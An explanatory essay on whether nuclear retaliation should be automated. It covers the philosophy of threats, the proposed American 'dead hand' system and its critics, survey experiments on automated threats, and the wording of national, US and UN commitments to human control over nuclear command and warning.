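Philosophers have argued about whether a rational person can sincerely threaten to do something that would be irrational to do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a nuclear attack does 100 units of damage to a country, and that retaliating leads to further strikes that do another 100. Without a threat, the chance of an attack is 10 percent, so the expected damage is 10 units. If the country sincerely intends to retaliate and its enemy knows this, the chance falls to 1 percent, and the expected damage is 1 percent of 200, or 2 units. Intending to retaliate is the better policy, but if the attack comes anyway, carrying out the threat doubles the damage.

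Gregory Kavka argued in 1978 that both judgements are correct. It can be rational, and even right, to form an intention that it would be irrational and wrong to act on. But a rational leader would find it hard to sincerely intend something while knowing there will be no reason to do it. Kavka later illustrated this with a story about a billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness, and the money arrives before the time to drink it. By then there is no reason to drink, and someone who knows this in advance may be unable to form the intention at midnight.

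David Gauthier replied in 1984 that a rational person should judge the whole policy. If adopting the intention was the best choice, given the chance that it would fail, then acting on it is rational too. On this view, a leader who calculated that the threat was worth making has no grounds for abandoning it just because it failed, which had a 1 percent chance of happening. By 1994 Gauthier had withdrawn this argument for threats such as nuclear retaliation, and held that it is not rational to carry out a failed threat if doing so leaves a person worse off than if they had never made it.

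If Kavka is right, a machine could do something that a rational leader cannot, because it would retaliate without having to intend anything. On Gauthier's earlier view, a rational leader would retaliate anyway, so a machine would be useful only if the leader were dead or the enemy doubted the threat. Kavka's view seems stronger, since a good policy doesn't make the deaths from retaliation any less real. But both arguments assume that an attack has happened and that everyone knows it. A leader bound by a machine to retaliate would have to rely on its sensors, which could report an attack that hasn't happened.

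### The proposal for an American dead hand

The best-known public case for building such a machine is *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), by the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin. They worried mainly about whether the United States would be able to retaliate. They argued that new weapons could leave American leaders far less time than ballistic missiles do, and quoted a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive undetected and could destroy parts of the command system before the main attack.

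They considered three other ways out. The United States could make its forces more likely to survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways, but it would then have to accept many American deaths before it retaliated. It could plan to attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to strike. Or it could station weapons close to its rivals, so that they had as little time to respond as Americans did and might agree to arms control. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose the response the president had set in advance for that kind of attack, and direct it.

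Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged some of the weaknesses, including that an AI program can't learn nuclear war by practising it over and over, as it can with the board game Go. They also wrote that they mainly wanted people to face the shrinking time for decisions, whichever option the country chose.

Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* described the system in more detail. In peacetime, a new president would work through attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and remind the president of the choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. A president in a crisis could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary, hoping to encourage restraint. Several algorithms of different designs would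 have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they did not.

Despite the name, the American system differs from Perimeter in what could trigger it. Perimeter was designed to wait for nuclear explosions, while the American system could act on incoming weapons, as Field (2019) noted at the time in *Strangelove redux*. It would be an automated form of launch on warning that would not require a nuclear explosion, the condition a false alarm is least likely to meet.

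Lin wrote in 2025 that "no serious proposal has emerged" to entrust a computer with the decision to launch. Lowther and McGiffin might agree, since they say their system avoids giving AI decision-making authority because the president has already decided and the machine only carries out the decision. But the president has decided only what to do *if* a certain attack occurs. In automatic mode, the machine determines whether it has occurred, which officers judged correctly in 1979 and 1980. Lin is correct that no government is publicly known to have proposed this, but too dismissive if the sentence is meant to cover published arguments. Lowther and McGiffin, both specialists, have made the case twice, in detail, in a journal that defence officials read.

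### What the critics answered

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) disputes the claim that new weapons leave leaders less time. Russia's Avangard glider, which rides a missile into space and then manoeuvres through the atmosphere, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental warhead, so leaders have more time between launch and impact. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can attack ports and coastal cities, but not the headquarters of US Strategic Command in Nebraska. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. O'Brien thinks that Russia built the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, which is also what President Putin has said.

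O'Brien argues persuasively that a glider takes longer to arrive than a ballistic warhead, but it also flies lower, so ground radars would detect it later. A president who wanted radar to confirm the satellite warning could therefore have less time after confirmation, despite the longer flight. O'Brien accepts that gliders are harder to track and that their targets would be uncertain.

The more important reply is that the United States doesn't need to answer within six minutes. Some of its missile submarines are always at sea, where an attacker can't find and destroy them. Michael Horowitz told Field that a country with forces that can survive a first strike "can probably absorb some of these variations in speed". Lowther and McGiffin object that retaliation would then come after the first strike had landed. This is true, but launching faster wouldn't stop warheads already in flight. At best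 it would save American missiles from destruction, or destroy enemy weapons still on the ground.

Submarines still need someone to order them to fire. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, spare communications, British-style letters of last resort, or a presidential aircraft that can refuel in mid-air to stay up longer. All would make a decapitation strike less likely to work, and none could start a war because of a software bug.

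O'Brien also asks how the machine would cope in a war. A Go program always has accurate data on where the pieces are, but a wartime enemy would feed false data to American sensors and attack the satellites and networks that carry the real data. Missing data would pose the same dilemma as jamming, and a machine that waited would have little advantage over the people it replaced.

The argument from submarines is strongest for the United States and could weaken with time. Lin notes that submarines survive because they are small vessels in large oceans, and that AI combined with better sensors might make them easier to find. Other countries are less secure to begin with. Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to appeal most to states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. They cite research suggesting that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack, while American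 officials worry more about a false alarm. In the threshold formula, a missed attack is worse for a state with few surviving forces, so that state would accept weaker evidence before launching.

### Testing automated threats on the public and on Parliament

No state has publicly used an automated nuclear system to threaten another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested such threats with survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces in Estonia.

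In the first study, half of the participants read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". Both groups were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the second group was also told that the automated system was switched on.

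For the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, reasoning that a real system might have an override and the stark wording could have exaggerated the effect. They used the milder wording again with members of Parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each one read both versions, in random order.

| | First study | Second study | Third study |
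|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Text named a final decision-maker | Yes | No | No |
| Was the automated threat more believable? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Were people more willing to back down? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

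In the first study, 20 percent of participants strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was ordinary. But between 42 and 47 percent still supported using missiles or aircraft, depending on the version they read. If NATO had acted on that view, the automated threat would have led to a nuclear launch, while Putin could have chosen not to carry out the ordinary one.

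The results for MPs are odd. The automated threat made them more willing to back down, yet they put the chance of a nuclear strike at roughly 40 percent whether or not the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, or that they thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The difference could also be due to chance, since nine percentage points of 117 people is only about ten MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz's later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), calls the effects "meaningful but modest" and acknowledges the inconsistency.

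More importantly, the experiments tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first. Putin threatened a nuclear strike in response to *conventional* intervention, to keep territory that Russia had just seized. Most people would doubt that threat from a human leader, because carrying it out could bring nuclear retaliation on Russia, so automating it could remove a lot of doubt. A threat to answer a nuclear attack with a nuclear attack is much easier to believe, even from a human leader. We therefore can't use the 12.3 points to estimate how much a dead hand would add to deterrence of a first strike, and the real figure could be close to zero.

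A state could use an automated system to protect an invasion, a danger that the experiments identify but Lowther and McGiffin's articles leave out. Better-protected submarines would reduce the temptation to automate out of fear, but they would have less effect on a government that wanted the system for blackmail.

Participants in the first study also thought an accidental Russian launch was about 13 percentage points more likely with the automated system, although MPs saw no clear difference. This fear may have helped the threat work. Schelling wrote about "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state frightens its opponent by creating a risk that neither of them fully controls. An unreliable machine could frighten an opponent for that reason, but the state that owns it runs the same risk.

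### A commitment that nobody can see

In the game of chicken, throwing the steering wheel out of the window works only if the other driver sees it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state would struggle to show that it had automated its launch decision, because the automation is in software. A state that automated the decision but could not show it would give up control without gaining any deterrence.

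Letting an adversary inspect the code would reveal the threshold and any weakness in the program, and it would not prove that the same code was running the next day. A public test could show that the system works, but not that it is switched on or that nobody can stop it. If an automated threat brings an advantage, a government also has good reason to claim that it has automated retaliation while secretly keeping a person in charge. The participants in the British experiments did not face this problem because the researchers told them that intelligence agencies had confirmed everything. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that partial belief may be enough. The threshold formula supports this when the possible loss is very large, but by the same reasoning partial belief in a human leader's threat would also be enough.

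A bluff might deter an enemy without the risk of an automatic mistake. But an adversary who believed that a machine was ready to fire on any sign of attack might put its own forces on alert, or try to disable the machine before a malfunction killed everyone. The same could happen if an American president announced a switch to automatic mode during a crisis, because Moscow or Beijing might see the announcement as the last step before a first strike.

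The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character complains that the whole point of a doomsday machine is lost if its owner keeps it secret, and he is right if the machine is meant to deter. Lowther and McGiffin write that Washington eventually learned of Perimeter and signalled in its nuclear doctrine that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. If so, the system had some deterrent effect once Washington knew about it, but they don't say when that was.

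The secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, as former Soviet officers have said. Leaders who know how the system works don't need a public demonstration or an irrevocable commitment, and would probably prefer to be able to switch it off when an alarm proves false. Secrecy is not strong evidence for this account, since the Soviet state kept most military matters secret, and veterans of the system had reason to describe it favorably. But the account fits the design, which kept the system off in normal times and let it act only after explosions. A system built mainly to frighten Washington would have needed publicity, which the 1985 proposal for full automation included.

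### The price of removing "no"

Taking away a leader's power to refuse may make the threat more credible, but it also removes the last chance to correct a mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses Perimeter to illustrate this double effect of credible commitments, warning that once such a system was triggered, there would be little chance to override it or de-escalate.

In the earlier example, the machine left a 1 percent chance of attack and an expected loss of 2. Suppose a human leader's threat deters less well, leaving a 2 percent chance of attack, but the leader would not retaliate after an attack. The expected loss is then 2 percent of 100, which is also 2, so the machine has no advantage even without counting false alarms. If the human threat were much weaker and left a 5 percent chance of attack, the machine would reduce the expected loss by 3. But a mistaken launch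 that started a nuclear war would mean a loss of 200, so the machine would be worth having only if it added less than a 1.5 percent chance of such a launch.

That is a demanding standard. Suppose leaders switch the machine to automatic for a 30-day crisis, and it relies on the invented sensor from earlier, which gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 ten-minute periods. The chance of at least one false alarm in the 30 days is about 35 percent. If the machine needs two such sensors to agree and their errors are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000, which easily meets the standard. But if a shared fault makes both sensors give a false alarm in one of every 100,000 periods, the chance rises to about 4 percent. The case for the machine therefore depends on how often shared faults occur in a crisis, which nobody has measured.

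An override switch would let a person cancel a mistaken launch. But if the adversary knows about the switch, retaliation again depends partly on a human decision, and an attacker could strike and then threaten worse unless the leader cancels the retaliation. If the switch is secret, the adversary may still guess that it exists, because few leaders would give up all control. A switch is also useful only if someone has the time and information to use it, and the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado largely lacked both.

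However, an override would probably only slightly reduce the credibility of a threat meant to deter a large nuclear attack. If retaliation would be 99 times as bad for the attacker as success would be good, the attacker would need to be more than 99 percent sure that someone would use the override before attacking was worth the risk. An override would also be useful after a real attack, because a government that wants to end a war must be able to stop its own side from firing. It would weaken the threat more when the stakes are lower, as in the Estonian scenario, but there the threat protects an invasion, so the rest of the world has little reason to want it strengthened.

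Lowther and McGiffin's rule that a person must step in when the algorithms disagree is a partial override. It would catch an error made by only some of the algorithms but miss one they all made, which could happen if engineers trained them all on the same simulated attacks. An enemy who knew the rule might also try to make the algorithms disagree, and so gain the few minutes the system was supposed to save.

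The timing of the irrevocable step matters more than the number of switches. The ability to say no is most valuable before any warhead has exploded. Once many have, a firm commitment to retaliate reduces safety much less. A state that wanted some of the benefit of a fixed "yes" could therefore let people cancel at any point until many warheads had exploded. It would have to accept losing some missiles on the ground, and it would need submarines or other forces that could survive the wait, which would also reduce its need for an automated system.

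## What the rules on human control require

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons. The promises are each a sentence or two long, and small differences in wording determine how many of the steps from sensor to launch each one covers.

### The written promises

The Biden administration made the broadest American promise in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which committed the United States to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the work of warning a president that an attack is under way. But a later administration can replace a posture review without asking Congress.

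The preamble of UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes Britain and France's long-standing policy of human "control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions". The United States had joined them in using that wording in a 2022 paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Britain's Defence AI Strategy of the same year also promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. That phrase establishes who is in charge but not how that person learns of an attack.

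On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not cover the steps that inform that decision or carry it out. China or the United States could automate its whole warning system and still keep this promise, as long as a person decided whether to use the weapons.

### American law

Congress wrote a narrower promise into law in December 2024, in the annual defence policy act. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons.

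Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while keeping final authorisation firmly under human control. The wording supports the claim about early warning better than the claim about authorisation. The section is written on the assumption that the president decides, and it protects the human acts that follow, such as crews turning their keys. It sets no penalty or reporting duty and does not define "positive human actions".

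A stricter rule is pending in a draft of the defence act, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill eight days earlier. By mid-November Congress had not agreed on the act, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain because of disputes over spending and Iran.

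Neither the law nor the draft's nuclear ban would stop AI from analysing warnings. The commander of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball quotes the remark in the speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The remark is about the command's work in general, so it does not show that AI judges missile warnings.

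### How the nuclear-armed states voted

Resolution 80/23, which Mexico proposed, was the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

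The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were six nuclear-armed states, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, write that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. If so, China, India and Pakistan abstained, since they were not among the opponents.

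| State | Vote on 80/23 | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Human control over the decision (with China); human acts in carrying it out (by law) |
| Britain | Against | Human control of actions critical to informing and executing decisions |
| France | Against | The same as Britain |
| Russia | Against | No need for more limits on military AI |
| China | Abstained | Human control over the decision |
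| India | Abstained | Humans should take the decision |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Warns against military AI without human control |
| Israel | Against | Does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | Against | "Automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system |

The United States, Britain and France had all promised human control, so a vote against the resolution was not necessarily a vote for automation. The best-known American objection was to a companion resolution on military AI in general. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) quotes the delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". In October 2026 the United States again argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military AI, as PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reported.

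That objection probably does not explain the British and French votes. Only five states opposed the companion resolution in committee, and neither Britain nor France was among them. The two countries may have disliked something specific to the nuclear text, such as its call for total elimination or its demand that they publish their policies.

Russia's position is harder to establish. The resolution's preamble mentions American, Chinese, British and French statements but no Russian one. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports in a single line that Russia's UN ambassador saw no reason for additional restrictions on military AI. The source is weak, and the remark does not address nuclear launch. Russia could oppose new rules and still require a person to give the launch order, and most accounts of its command system suggest that it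 does require this.

India abstained, but in October 2026 its delegate, Manish Tewari, told the disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*. This is close to the wording Biden and Xi used and, like theirs, does not mention early warning.

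By contrast, North Korea's law on nuclear forces, adopted in September 2022, calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The strike would follow a plan decided in advance. The law does not mention a computer. Like the American Furtherance orders of the 1950s and 1960s, it could mean that officers must launch without waiting for a leader's decision.

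### The treaty conferences of 2026

The NPT's members did not agree on any text about AI in 2026. Their review conference ended on 22 May without an outcome document, mainly because of a dispute between the United States and Iran, and its president never put the final draft to the delegates. InDepthNews reports that negotiators dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command from earlier drafts after Russia alone opposed it. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes two other paragraphs that negotiators removed, apparently because of Russian objections, but does not mention AI, so the claim that Russia opposed the AI passage comes from only one outlet. The next review conference is in 2031.

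In a joint declaration on 4 December 2026, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in early-warning, command and communications systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). The states that support the declaration therefore have no launch decisions to automate.

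### Four questions about the wording

How much protection these texts give depends partly on whether they cover the information behind a launch order.

| Text | What people must control | Does it cover the information behind the order? |
|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes, if the action counts as critical |
| British and French policy | Actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions | Yes, with the same condition |
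| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Acts that carry out the president's decisions | No, though AI should not compromise checks on orders |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Probably, though it does not name early warning |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | Not in its nuclear ban |

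Governments have considerable room to interpret the word "critical." A program that declares an attack is surely critical to informing a president, but one that discards doubtful radar tracks before anyone sees them might look like routine filtering, even though it could remove the one track that would have exposed a false alarm.

None of these texts specifies who may set the thresholds. A president, a general or a contractor's engineer could choose the level of confidence at which a screen shows "attack", and a person would still make the final decision. A learned system is harder to classify, because training may set the threshold without anyone choosing a number. The Assembly's demand for "control and oversight" could be read as requiring a person to approve that threshold, but the resolution does not state this explicitly.

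The texts also neither require nor forbid an "undetermined" output, so software that can answer only yes or no would comply with all of them. The Senate draft comes closest to addressing the issue. Its general rules for autonomous weapons and military AI require systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data. That data could show a controller how uncertain the software's answer was, but only if the rules apply to warning software and "adequate" data includes uncertainty.

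No text requires the person to see evidence that did not pass through the machine. British and French officials promise human "involvement" in informing decisions, but an officer who reads a machine's score aloud to the president would count as involved. General Assembly resolution 80/23 mentions automation bias, but as a problem "impacting training data and algorithmic design", whereas the experiments found it in the people who use the machine. A state could therefore correct its data and algorithms and still have an officer who accepts whatever appears on the screen.

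### How a person can be left with only a yes

The table below applies three of the promises to four possible arrangements. The answers are interpretations of the wording, since no government has published an official one this detailed.

| Arrangement | Biden and Xi | Section 1638 | 2022 posture review |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer sees only a machine's score and confirms the alarm; the president then decides | Complies | Complies | Complies |
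| The president sees one strike, chosen by a machine, and approves it or runs out of time | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| The president chooses a response in advance; a machine later identifies the attack and orders the launch; crews turn their keys | Arguable | Arguable | Breaks the promise |
| A machine launches unless a person stops it | Arguable | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |

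The officer in the first arrangement could confirm every alarm, true or false, without breaking any of the three promises. The president in the second arrangement can refuse the proposed strike but has nothing to compare it with.

Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode resembles the third arrangement. If they are right that the president has already decided, it satisfies the statement by Biden and Xi. It might also satisfy Section 1638, since crews would still carry out that decision by hand. But the 2022 wording requires a person to be involved in informing the decision, and in automatic mode no person judges whether the attack is real.

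Rules written only for AI also don't cover automation by procedure, such as standing orders that oblige a bunker crew to launch once three lights are on. In that case people are in the loop, and the equipment may contain no AI. The demand in resolution 80/23 is broader because it applies to all nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology".

### Johnson v. Weinberger

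In the 1980s Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to stop the government from firing missiles as soon as computers concluded that the country was under attack. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility supported the suit. Johnson asked the courts to decide whether this policy, known as launch on warning, gave computers a decision that the Constitution reserves for people. He argued that it violated the power of Congress to declare war.

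The courts did not rule on that argument. In 1984 a federal district judge dismissed the case because it raised political issues that courts were not competent to decide. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported that an appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985 because it found no evidence that the government had officially adopted a launch-on-warning policy. Johnson sued again over the government's ability to launch on warning, and in 1988 the same appeals court treated the dispute as a political question.

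The 1985 ruling relied on the difference between having an option and adopting a policy. Johnson therefore had to prove that a policy had been adopted, which was almost impossible because the plans that could have proved it were secret.

Johnson's argument was weaker on the role of computers. A president would still have had to order the launch, so the government could reply that a person made the decision. Johnson needed to show that the deadline and the lack of other evidence made that decision a formality. The newer promises of human control allow the same reply, because they require a human decision but don't set a minimum for what the person must know.

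A prohibition like the one in the Senate draft would give judges a specific text to interpret. But a plaintiff would still have to show a personal injury and obtain evidence about a secret system, so Congress is better placed than a private citizen to enforce the prohibition.

### Why the promises are hard to verify

Arms-control treaties have mostly limited things inspectors can count, such as missiles and bombers, but whether a person controls a launch decision depends on software, procedures and habits. An inspector could watch an officer approve a simulated launch without learning whether the officer would ever refuse.

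A state trying to show that it has *not* automated its launch decision therefore has much the same problem as one trying to show that it has. Inspectors who saw only part of the system could miss an automatic mode hidden elsewhere, but showing them all of it would reveal the communication routes that an enemy would most like to cut.

A secret automatic system would not deter anyone, but leaders who fear a decapitation strike might still want one. Verification would matter most for states with that fear, which would also have the strongest reasons to refuse it.

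Testing the people would be easier than inspecting the code. Suppose a state gave its warning officers 59 simulated false alarms, and they rejected all of them. If officers wrongly confirmed 5 percent of such alarms on average, the chance of a perfect result would be 0.95^59, or slightly under 5 percent. The state could then be about 95 percent confident that their error rate was below 5 percent. The test would also have to include simulations of real attacks, to catch officers who reject every alarm.

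Such tests are limited because officers may behave differently when they suspect a drill, and simulated alarms may be easier to recognise than real ones. Staff would have to keep the tests off the live warning system to avoid repeating the accident of November 1979. A foreign government would have little reason to believe the results, but a country's own legislature or auditors could examine them in secret.

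### Turning the promise into a procedure

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". Resolution 80/23 more modestly urges nuclear-weapon states to put human control into practice in their doctrines and voluntarily tell international forums how they do it, "without prejudice to national security". ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The national security qualification also lets each government decide how much to disclose.

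Governments have good reason to keep a threshold secret, but much less reason to hide how they set it. A government could announce that only named officials may change the threshold, that its software can report "undetermined", and that warning officers always receive one direct sensor feed. An enemy would learn little from this about evading detection. Other governments could not verify the announcement, but legislators and auditors would have specific commitments to check.

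The Senate committee's draft contains several requirements that could help. Operators of the autonomous and AI systems it covers would need to be able to intervene and take manual control, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of target-selection data and logic. The draft would also create a repository for failures and near misses. NORAD had no such record of its computer and communication faults before June 1980.

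The draft calls for "ultimate human responsibility", which is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because a government can hold an officer responsible for approving a false alarm without giving that officer any way to tell that it is false. The committee would leave testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technologies it regulates.

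Gillibrand's proposal would protect an earlier stage by keeping AI out of nuclear targeting. Kimball warns that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of the plans as well as of the decisions. A president with six minutes chooses among options that others have prepared. If software wrote those options, the president might be approving choices that nobody had examined closely. But targeting already involves a great deal of computing, from analysing images to calculating flight paths, so a total ban would need a workable definition of AI. It might also remove tools that catch human mistakes. Requiring planners to review and sign each option in peacetime would be easier to enforce, and would take no time from the president during an alarm.

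Since 1998, India has pressed for a physical safeguard through a yearly UN resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. If warheads were stored away from their missiles, inspectors could verify this more easily than they could check software, and no automated system could launch the weapons immediately. The usual objection to de-alerting is that a known delay could invite an attack.
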